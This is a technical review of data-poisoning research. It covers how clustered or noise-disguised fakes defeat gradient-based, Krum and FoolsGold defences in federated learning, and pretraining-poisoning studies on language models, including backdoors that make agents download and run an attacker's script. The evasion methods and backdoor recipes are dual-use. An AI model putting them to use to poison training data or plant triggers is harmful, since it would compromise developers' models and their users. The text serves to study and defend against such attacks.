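Although *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* warns about clustered fakes, it proposes a defence that removes isolated examples. Like Sever, the defence compares examples' gradients. It is mainly a defence against targeted attacks, which make small changes to a few hundred correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image.

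In one such attack, Gradient Matching, only about 8 percent of the 500 poisoned images made the attack succeed. Each of these started from a different image and was altered in its own way towards the gradient the attacker wanted, so during training their gradients differed from one another and from those of clean images. The other poisoned images formed larger groups but had little effect.

The defender trains normally for a while. Then, every few passes through the data, the defender picks representative examples from each class so that each remaining example has a representative with a similar gradient. The defender assigns each example to its nearest representative and deletes any representative that has no other example assigned to it.

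With the full training schedule, the defence reduced Gradient Matching's success from 45 percent to about 2 percent at the mildest setting, while test accuracy fell from 95 to 92.5 percent. Stricter settings reduced success to about 1 percent but lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. The attack still succeeded 10 percent of the time against spectral signatures and 11 percent against activation clustering. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack without a visible trigger in the training images, the defence reduced success from 79 to 12 percent.

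Poisoned examples placed close together would defeat the deletion rule. If two have nearly identical gradients and one becomes a representative, the other joins its group, and the defender keeps both. An attacker would need only pairs of effective poisoned examples, provided that each pair stayed together throughout training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* acknowledges that an adaptive attacker would need clusters. It argues that coordinating the gradients would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, and that starting from similar images would not be enough to produce clusters. It does not test such an attack, and leaves open whether a better choice of starting images could work.

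That argument is plausible for attacks that have to disguise each fake separately. It is less convincing for an ordinary backdoor, where every fake has the same trigger and the same wrong label. Those fakes tend to cluster in the network's features, and probably in its gradients too, without extra effort by the attacker.

The success rates for targeted attacks are also averages over many targets. Gradient Matching's 45 percent success rate comes from 100 poisoned datasets, each aimed at a different test image. Some images are much easier to target than others, and how a clean model learns helps predict which ones. An attacker who can choose among targets will prefer the easy ones, so a defence that cuts the average success rate to 1 percent may still leave particular images exposed. A defender could identify those images in advance and protect them separately.

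### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that tuning cannot make backdoor detection work in general. Robust statistics requires a description of the clean data, and nobody has an adequate one for natural images. Without it, a trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature that appears in some training images and helps predict a label.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. A network trained on the result tends to classify other things as cats when they have a hat. But a collection of unaltered photographs could also contain many cats in hats, and the network would learn the same association. Similar "backdoors" exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network classify the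 picture as a tennis ball, and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" a more likely classification.

If an attacker and an honest photographer could have produced the same dataset, no algorithm given only the dataset can tell which one did. Every defence therefore needs an assumption. The clustering defences assume that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones by their features. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy. That last assumption would let a defender safely ignore small groups, but Khaddaj and colleagues consider it unrealistic because many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples.

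They propose instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a feature when k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

g(k + 1) − g(k),

the benefit of adding one more. An effective backdoor must be strong at some k, because the model ignores the trigger without fakes and obeys it with enough of them. The defence looks for groups of examples that help the model fit one another, so it treats mutual support as suspicious even if the examples don't look alike.

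Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these effects by training 100,000 networks on random halves of each poisoned dataset. After they removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data, or a fifth in one case, accuracy on images with the trigger came within 1 percentage point of accuracy on clean images in all eight tests. The method at first failed when there were very many poisoned images, because a random half of the dataset already contained enough of them to teach the backdoor, so adding one more made no difference. Training on smaller random subsets fixed this.

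Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, and this loss may fall mostly on a few groups. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, where adding photographs of the breed quickly improves accuracy on the others. A method that removes the strongest feature could therefore remove the breed. If the breed made up 1 percent of the test images and the model then misclassified all of them, overall accuracy would fall by at most 1 point.

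Some experiments suggest that these defences can still work when a class is diverse. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets", and spectral signatures still removed every fake added to it. Chen and colleagues got similar results with a class containing many kinds of warning sign, and suggest that training does little to make a network separate images that share a label. But cats and dogs each made up half of the honest pets, and both experiments measured how well the defence found fakes, not whether it kept a small honest group.

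Activation clustering can raise false alarms on clean data. In two of five runs on CIFAR-10 with no poisoned images, Tamang's version flagged about 1,700 of the 50,000 images in one run and 1,500 in the other. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that networks had learned from ordinary data, and found that activation clustering often rated entirely clean sets of images as more suspicious than sets containing such triggers.

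A person who inspects the flagged images can correct some of these mistakes. This is easy for stop signs labelled as speed limits but much harder for correctly labelled cats in hats, because the defender would need to know who supplied the pictures.

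## Experiments with fake participants in distributed training

Federated learning lets developers train a model on data they never see. A server sends the current model to many participants, such as phones, and each trains it briefly on its own data. Each participant then sends back an update, which lists the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict words and emoji, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025).

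An attacker can gain influence by registering many fake participants, known as sybils. This can be done with a laptop running phone emulators, according to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024). In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding the images of one digit, and added fakes that labelled 1s as 7s. With one fake, the model misclassified 36 percent of 1s as 7s. A second fake raised this to 96 percent, because the fakes then outnumbered the only honest participant with any 1s.

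The server can't inspect the participants' data, so it has to evaluate the updates they send. Each update is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and updates from fake participants that push the model the same way can form a cluster there.

### Krum and the closest neighbours

Plain averaging offers no protection because one bad update can move the mean arbitrarily far. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) first consider keeping the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding fake participants can defeat this rule. One submits an update far from the rest, which shifts the overall average, and the other submits an update exactly at that average, which the rule selects because its total squared distance is the smallest.

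Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. If at most f of the n participants are fake, the server scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then applies only the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

The guarantee for Krum assumes that honest participants draw their data independently from the same source. Their updates then scatter around the true gradient g, with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. If 2f + 2 < n, the expected output is within ησ√d of g, where

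η² = 2[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)].

With 20 participants and 4 fakes, η is about 9.55. If the gradient g is longer than 9.55σ√d, Krum's output points in roughly the right direction on average. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a solution, so this guarantee eventually stops applying.

Suppose σ is 1 and the four fakes are identical, at a distance s from the honest mean. Krum adds up 14 squared distances for each update. The expected squared distance is 2d between two honest updates, because both vary, and d + s² between an honest update and a fake. A fake has three copies at distance zero, so it needs only 11 honest neighbours and its expected score is 11(d + s²). If s is greater than √d, an honest update's 14 nearest neighbours are all honest, which gives it a score of 28d. The fake therefore wins if

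11(d + s²) < 28d, or s < √(17d/11) ≈ 1.24√d.

The fake also has the lowest score at any distance below √d. At these distances, the fakes count among the honest updates' neighbours, which lowers the honest updates' scores, but not below the fake's.

With 10,000 parameters, honest updates lie about 100 units from their mean, but Krum can select a fake update as far as 124 units from that mean. Selecting it moves the result by the full 124 units, whereas averaging all 20 updates would move it by about 25.

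The fakes win only partly because they are copies of one another. Even a single fake wins at any distance below √d, because it has no random noise and so lies closer to the honest updates than they do to one another. Compactness therefore helps the attacker against Krum, whereas four fakes with as much noise as honest updates would score 28d + 11s² and lose on average, though they could still win by chance when s is small.

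None of this contradicts the guarantee, because a displacement of 1.24√d barely changes the direction of a gradient longer than 9.55√d. But once the gradient is shorter than 1.24√d, the fakes can point the opposite way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that Krum can select a small, reversed copy of the average honest update when all but two of the neighbours counted for each fake are copies of it. The median can also end up with the wrong sign. Honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.1, but adding fakes at −4 and −2 makes the median −0.1.

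*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a tighter error bound for a slightly modified Krum. With 20 participants and 4 fakes, the squared error is at most 8 times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean, so the error in the example is at most about 2.8√d.

### Colluding updates within normal variation

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers don't need to see the honest updates. The fake participants first compute honest updates on their own data and use them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate. They then all send

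μ + zσ

in every coordinate. If each coordinate has variance 1, this is a displacement of z√d.

To choose z, the attacker works out how many honest values must lie beyond the fakes for the fakes to control the median. With 24 fakes among 50 participants, two are enough. About 4 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker can set z to 1.75.

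Baruch and colleagues tested plain averaging, Krum, a trimmed mean and Bulyan with 51 participants. The trimmed mean averages only the values nearest the median in each coordinate, and Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy without an attack was 59.6 percent. With a fifth of the participants fake and z at 1, accuracy fell by 28 percent of that value under averaging, 45 percent under the trimmed mean, 52 percent under Bulyan and 66 percent under Krum. Even with 5 percent fakes, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

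Averaging did best because it dilutes the fakes, so they shift each coordinate by only 0.2 standard deviations. On MNIST, the attack used 12 fakes and a z of 1.5. The expected-distance calculation gives a limit of 1.36 for these numbers, but Krum still selected the fakes, so the calculation is only a rough guide to real updates.

The same method can plant a backdoor. The next table shows the results with 12 fake participants and a z of only 0.2, where the trigger is a bright square in the corner of the image.

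| Rule | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Plain averaging is still a poor defence. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight, the backdoor worked every time on MNIST under averaging. An attacker can also reserve one fake participant to send a very large update.

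### FoolsGold and the penalty for similarity

Fung and colleagues took the opposite approach to Krum. Their defence, FoolsGold, has the server add up each participant's updates over all rounds and compare the directions of these totals. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles, because an attacker can easily change an update's length without changing its direction. Totals are more reliable than single updates, which vary with the small random sample of data behind them.

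If a participant's highest similarity to anyone else is v, its initial weight α is 1 − v. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and then replaces each with

ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5,

cut off at 0 and 1. Leaving the rescaling aside, a participant with a highest similarity above about 0.62 loses all influence, while one below 0.38 keeps full weight. A further correction protects honest participants who happen to resemble a fake.

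FoolsGold gives identical fakes no weight, however many there are, and it largely stopped an attack by 990 fakes against 10 honest participants. Multi-Krum failed once fakes made up more than a third of the participants, even though the server knew exactly how many fakes there were. Multi-Krum also tended to discard honest participants when they held different kinds of data, because their updates varied more than the fakes' did.

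FoolsGold is weakest against a lone attacker, because it looks for participants whose updates resemble each other. In tests on networks that classify graphs, *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) found that a lone attacker's backdoor survived while the model failed at its ordinary task, probably because FoolsGold gave the attacker more weight than the honest participants. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one fake participant. On MNIST, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time, which neither defence could do alone.

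### Making fakes look different

Two fakes can hide their similarity by adding opposite noise. If both want to send the update a, one sends a + ζ and the other a − ζ. The noise cancels when the server adds the updates, so the attack loses nothing. If ζ is at right angles to a and z times as long, the similarity between the two updates is

(1 − z²)/(1 + z²).

This is zero when the noise is as long as the update, and it falls below 0.38 when the noise is about two thirds as long. The attacker has to repeat the same noise in every round, because fresh noise would mostly average out of the totals.

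Fung and colleagues found that this trick defeats FoolsGold if the server compares all the parameters. On MNIST, the attacker can put the noise in parameters for the black border of the image, which hardly affect the predictions. Comparing only the most influential tenth of the parameters stopped the attack. Comparing only 1 percent made honest participants look alike too, and accuracy began to fall.

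A more patient attacker can track the similarity among the fakes, sending harmful updates only when it is below a chosen limit and noise otherwise. With a limit of 0.01, the attack needed at least 10 fakes for every honest participant working against them. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough fakes and a suitable limit can defeat their defence, although finding that limit is difficult without knowing the number of honest participants.

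### When honest participants are alike

FoolsGold can also penalise honest participants who hold similar data. Fung and colleagues tested this by varying how much the participants' data overlapped, and the attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time in every combination. They found that honest updates still differed because of random sampling, while the fake participants' shared goal kept their updates similar.

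Later tests were less favourable to FoolsGold. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), a standard backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 76 percent of the time under FoolsGold and 88 percent under Multi-Krum when every participant had the same mix of data. When the mix differed between participants, the averages were 72 and 87 percent. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) reproduced FoolsGold's advantage over plain averaging but warns of false positives when honest participants have similar histories. *FL-Defender* (2022) found that FoolsGold worked well on a set of reviews, but describes this as the ideal setting for FoolsGold because the honest updates varied and the attackers' updates were very close together.

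The clearest example of the problem is the Mimic attack, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Every fake participant sends the same update as one honest participant, which increases that participant's influence at the expense of the others. No test of a single update can detect this, because the update is genuine. FoolsGold would remove the honest participant's update along with the copies.

### Newer defences and learned attacks

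Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, attacked several newer defences. FLAME shortens long updates and then keeps a group of participants whose updates point in similar directions and who make up more than half the total. MDAM smooths each participant's updates over time and keeps the n − f participants whose smoothed updates lie closest together. FLDetector predicts each update from earlier ones and flags participants whose updates don't match the predictions.

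The attackers start with updates that would plant a backdoor. They move these towards the average honest update until each is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 when the attackers knew neither the defence nor the honest participants' updates. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

| Share of fakes | FLAME | MDAM | FLDetector |
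|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 54% | 43% | 72% |
| 20% | 63% | 80% | 84% |

In *Defending the Edge*, FLAME held a standard backdoor to a 12 percent success rate, but the attack was not adapted to evade FLAME. *FedSurrogate* (2026) reports that FLAME often rejects honest participants when their data differ.

Attackers can also coordinate over time. Xie and colleagues found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out, because in later rounds more than 35 percent of the coordinates changed sign between rounds. In their attack, the fake participants choose a random direction at the start and push that way in every round, taking smaller steps if the server seems to be filtering them out. The attack broke eight defences, in many cases leaving the model no better than guessing. Xie and colleagues then tried to detect participants who always pushed the same way, but the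 fake participants could avoid detection by randomly flipping a few signs each round.

Some attacks and defences now learn from experience. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that, in one set of tests, an attack trained by reinforcement learning reduced accuracy to 69 percent under Krum and 28 percent under the median. The paper's own defence, which also learns how to weight participants, kept accuracy at 97 percent. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a wider move towards rules that adjust to feedback during training. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) instead has the server add synthetic updates before applying a trimmed mean or median. Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers usually test a defence against only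 a few attacks.

### Turning malicious gradients into training data

In the experiments so far, the fake participants could send any update they liked. Someone who supplies only training examples has less freedom, because the developer computes the gradients. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tested how much this restriction protects a neural network.

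At each training step, the attacker chooses a malicious gradient, for example by the method in *A Little Is Enough*. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of some images until their average gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one, and adds the images to the training batch. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and a typical network has far more parameters.

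With 1 percent fakes and basic gradient descent, three of four training runs diverged, leaving the model no better than chance. Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10 percent fakes, reduced the damage overall but still accepted more than 90 percent of these images at contamination levels of 1 and 5 percent. It almost never accepted images made to reverse the gradient directly.

When the developer used Adam, a common training method that rescales each step, the attack mainly slowed training and did not cause a collapse. With 20 percent fakes, the network took 22 passes through the data instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy, which was 62 percent instead of 67. Requiring the fakes to stay close to real images also weakened the attack.

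The attacker had other unusual advantages, including access to the model's current weights and the ability to insert new images at every step. Bouaziz and colleagues call this scenario impractical for now. Their experiment shows that poisoned data can destroy a neural network, but someone who plants web pages before training begins has far less control than this attacker did.

### What carries over to a scraped corpus

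Krum has the same weakness as the neighbour-distance score, so a cluster of documents could exploit it too. Krum and FoolsGold are also difficult to apply to a corpus, because a crawler doesn't reliably record who wrote each document. The developer can't count the participants or put a limit on the number of fakes, and most documents have no history of updates that would average out random variation.

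The usual defences against false identities don't fill this gap. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, divide them into trusted certificates, resource tests such as computing puzzles, and social network analysis. All of these need identifiable participants to check. A developer could treat each website as a participant, but an attacker can use several sites or add text to an honest one. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a similar problem in federated training of language models, where poisoned examples may be scattered through the data of participants who aren't malicious. It points out that defences such as FoolsGold and FLAME address only malicious participants.

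The developer of a scraped corpus has an important advantage over a server in distributed training, which is access to the training data. Baruch and colleagues note that such a server can't use activation clustering or spectral signatures. A corpus developer can use both, and can compare the gradients of individual documents as Sever does. The developer could also downweight similar documents, but legitimate web pages often repeat licences, product descriptions and news reports, so the false positives that occur with FoolsGold could be more common in text.

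## Poisoning experiments on language models

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions. An attacker who publishes web pages can poison only the pretraining data. Researchers used to measure such an attacker's power as a percentage of those data, which made large models look safe because the attacker would have to write so much text. Even 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens.

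Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 fake documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

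The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each fake document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues judged success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Text was already visibly degraded at a rise of 50. The attack failed with 100 fakes, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

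The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

### How the fakes are spread through training

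Poisoned examples can also be clustered in time, if many reach the model at once. Souly and colleagues studied this with Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with saved copies from throughout its training. They resumed training at the halfway point and planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German.

A model learns from a batch of examples at each training step. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10, 25 or 50 percent of the examples in some batches, and inserted these batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing of the poisoned batches hardly mattered. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but putting more of them in each batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps. If so, grouping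 the poisoned examples together doesn't help an attacker, and developers' usual random shuffling helps the attack.

The model learned the backdoor about as quickly at every stage of training tested. Whether training resumed from a copy of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of its 143,000 steps, about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread across batches, but with no clear pattern.

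The same held for fine-tuning, where the model trains on a much smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the language switch to work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

These backdoors were easier to remove than to prevent. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success fell almost to zero. But those examples directly corrected the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted may not have suitable examples.

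### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in a fuller training process. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor made them download and run a script controlled by the attacker. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them fake. They then gave each model three clean stages of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

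Some fakes were demonstrations, written as conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and runs the command. Others were declarations, which stated in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, that the trigger calls for the command. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

The table shows how often the declarations worked after all three stages, averaged over three training runs. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt, and their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one answer contains the malicious command.

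| Model size | File path, any of 32 answers | File path, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of its 32 answers produces the command is reasonable for an agent that will encounter the trigger many times, but a user who encounters it once faces the lower rate of 1.8 percent per answer. The successes also came disproportionately from certain prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8 percent chance per answer, about 44 percent would produce the command at least once in 32 answers, but only 10.5 percent did.

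Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. When the trigger was the file path, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0 percent after the first stage, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third. Demonstrations left a much weaker backdoor, with a final rate of 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a declaration teaches the model a supposed fact, which clean examples of good behaviour don't contradict.

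Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. After post-training, they never produced the command in response to a standard set of command-line prompts.

This attack took far more than a few hundred documents. At the average length of these fakes, 0.1 percent of the corpus is about 500,000 documents. With 250 fakes, the backdoor never worked at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 fakes and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 tries, and with 50,000 it did so on 0.8 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference is probably noise. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour such as writing gibberish, and other behaviours may need many more fakes.

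It is also unclear whether the number of fakes or their percentage of the data matters more for this backdoor. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 fakes in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 percent success, compared with 0.8 percent for the larger model with the same number of fakes in 100 billion tokens. Dilution may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size, and results varied widely between runs with identical settings. With the file path, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success ranged from 24 to 84 percent.

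### Preferences without a trigger

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a general preference instead of a backdoor. Their fake text favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model, in percentage points.

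| Model | Fakes, 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, after pretraining | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 65 million, after instruction tuning | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion, after pretraining | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| 1.3 billion, after instruction tuning | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after instruction tuning, and the largest kept about 14 percent. When Graf and colleagues removed the question-and-answer labels from the fakes to make them less conspicuous, the pretrained models still learned the preference, but the largest model lost it completely after tuning.

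In each run, these fakes repeated only 40 short texts of about 50 tokens each. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so each text would have appeared in its training data about 26,000 times at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent and about 260 times at 0.001 percent. A hundredfold increase in copies less than doubled the effect on the pretrained model and made almost no difference after tuning.

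Instruction tuning removed more of the preference from larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was strongest in their largest model after post-training. One possible reason is that clean post-training affects how a model answers ordinary questions but may never include the situation that triggers a backdoor. The two studies also used different training data and measures, so comparing them can't show whether the trigger explains the difference.

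### What an outlier filter would have to find

None of these pretraining experiments tested an outlier filter, so its effect has to be estimated. The idealised data with 10,000 features give a starting point. Suppose the 250 fakes form a tight cluster 100 units from the honest average, about as far out as an ordinary document. Treating their share of tokens as their share of documents, the variance formula from the section on suspicious directions gives an increase of

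ε(1 − ε)r² ≈ 0.0000016 × 100² = 0.016.

The variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1.016. To notice this, a defender would have to know the normal variance of web text to within about 1 percent in every direction. No developer knows it that precisely, so a spectral filter would stop immediately and keep all 250 fakes.

But a test that flags points with abnormally close neighbours would catch the same fakes. The number of fakes matters much less for this test, because even a few dozen copies are close enough together to be flagged.

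At 0.1 percent contamination, a cluster at the same distance would raise the variance from 1 to about 11, which a spectral filter could easily detect. However, Hu and colleagues deliberately varied their fakes, spreading the declarations over 20 technical fields with 500 topics in each and writing them in 50 styles. A representation based on topic or style would scatter these documents among honest ones. The fakes might still form a cluster inside a network that has learned the backdoor, as the stop signs with sticky notes did, but Hu and colleagues did not look for one. They expect filters that search for anomalies to find little.

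A model can learn from the gibberish fakes that gibberish follows the trigger, but it can't predict which tokens will appear, because the attacker picks each one at random from about 200,000 possibilities. Even the best possible prediction leaves an average loss of ln(200,000), or about 12, for each random token, several times the loss on ordinary English. Clustering can't reduce this loss, so a filter based on training loss would probably flag these documents, along with legitimate pages full of serial numbers or encoded files. The filter would not have this advantage against fakes that contain fluent declarations or German translations.

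Even a good filter might not remove enough fakes. In the gibberish experiments, 250 fakes worked and 100 did not, so a filter would have to remove 60 percent of 250 fakes, or 96 percent of 2,500, to leave only 100. It might also flag too many honest documents. If honest documents were as long as the fakes, the largest corpus would contain about 155 million of them. A filter that caught all 250 fakes but also flagged 0.1 percent of honest documents would flag about 620 honest documents for each fake.

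Partial weights might help less than their size suggests. When Souly and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo's training steps 16 times smaller, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success rose 4.5 times, from 20 to 90. This suggests that an attacker could make up for a low weight with a moderate number of extra documents, though it isn't a direct test of downweighting, because smaller steps also reduce the effect of the honest examples.

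### Why a good average can hide a bad trigger

The spectral filter protects only the mean, which the 250 fakes in the example would move by just 0.00016 units. Sever's guarantee and the 2017 limits for linear classifiers also concern averages over honest data, so neither rules out a backdoor.

Suppose a guarantee limits the average extra loss caused by poisoning to δ, and a fraction p of honest inputs contain the trigger. If the model behaves normally on all other inputs, its extra loss on inputs with the trigger can be as high as

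δ/p.

With δ at 0.001 and p at one in a billion, this limit is a million, which is too high to matter in practice. If honest inputs never contain the trigger, p is zero and the guarantee doesn't restrict the model's response to it. Ordinary test prompts also rarely or never contain the trigger, which is why the poisoned agents' benchmark scores looked normal.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied the average damage itself. They pretrained language models on different shares of corrupted text and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

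Cεᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They did not measure backdoors, and used larger shares of fakes than backdoor studies usually do. The exponent a was not a whole number. This is surprising, because Halder and colleagues prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined best model, the damage should normally grow with ε².

They explain the discrepancy with a regression model that includes a form of outlier downweighting. The learner has to estimate many separate quantities, and each example gives information about only one. Some honest examples have extremely large values, so the defender caps every example's influence. A low cap discards information from rare honest examples, while a high cap lets each fake example influence the estimates more. In this model, the fake examples get larger as the cap rises, as an informed attacker's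 would.

Halder and colleagues work out the cap that does the least harm overall. With that cap, and for one typical distribution of honest values, the average damage is proportional to ε if every quantity has plenty of honest examples, but to √ε if each has only a few. In the second case, cutting the number of fakes a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold.

When honest data are plentiful, they dilute the fakes everywhere. When data are scarce, most quantities receive no fakes and are unaffected, but a single fake can dominate any quantity it reaches. Lowering ε makes this rarer but does little to reduce the damage when it happens. A trigger that never occurs in honest text resembles the extreme case, a quantity with no honest examples. This is only an analogy, because the exact results apply to the regression model. Halder and colleagues present that model's connection to language-model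 training as a hypothesis.

### Does a larger dataset tolerate more fakes?

A developer needs a guarantee for each input, including inputs that contain a trigger. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general limit on such guarantees. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to handle a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of

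N/n

fakes for that input. The attacker in this setting knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove honest examples as well as add fakes.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In one of them, the learner has to memorise a separate answer for each of m equally common questions. It needs on the order of m random examples before it is likely to have seen a particular question. The attacker needs to change only the roughly N/m examples of that question.

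They also point to a defence that comes within a constant factor of the limit. The developer divides the data into k groups, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. Adding or removing one example can change at most one vote. If 800 of 1,000 models give the right answer and the other 200 agree on a wrong one, the attacker must add or remove about 300 examples to change the result. The defence doesn't rely on identifying suspicious examples, so clustering the fakes doesn't defeat it.

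Under the conjecture, the number of fakes a defence can tolerate grows with the dataset if n stays the same. In the gibberish experiments, the number needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew. The two are compatible because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, whereas Souly and colleagues trained a single model on all the data with no defence. A larger dataset lets a defender form more groups of size n, each with its own vote, but this doesn't help a developer who trains only one model.

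A larger dataset may not help even the best defender if the new text is irrelevant. Suppose the corpus size N doubles but the corpus gains no honest examples that help with a particular input. The number of random documents n that a learner has to read to find the same number of useful ones then also doubles, so N/n stays the same.

Voting among language models trained on separate parts of the data would greatly limit the size of each model. To guarantee the right answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that would all have answered correctly without the poisoning. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 520 million, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

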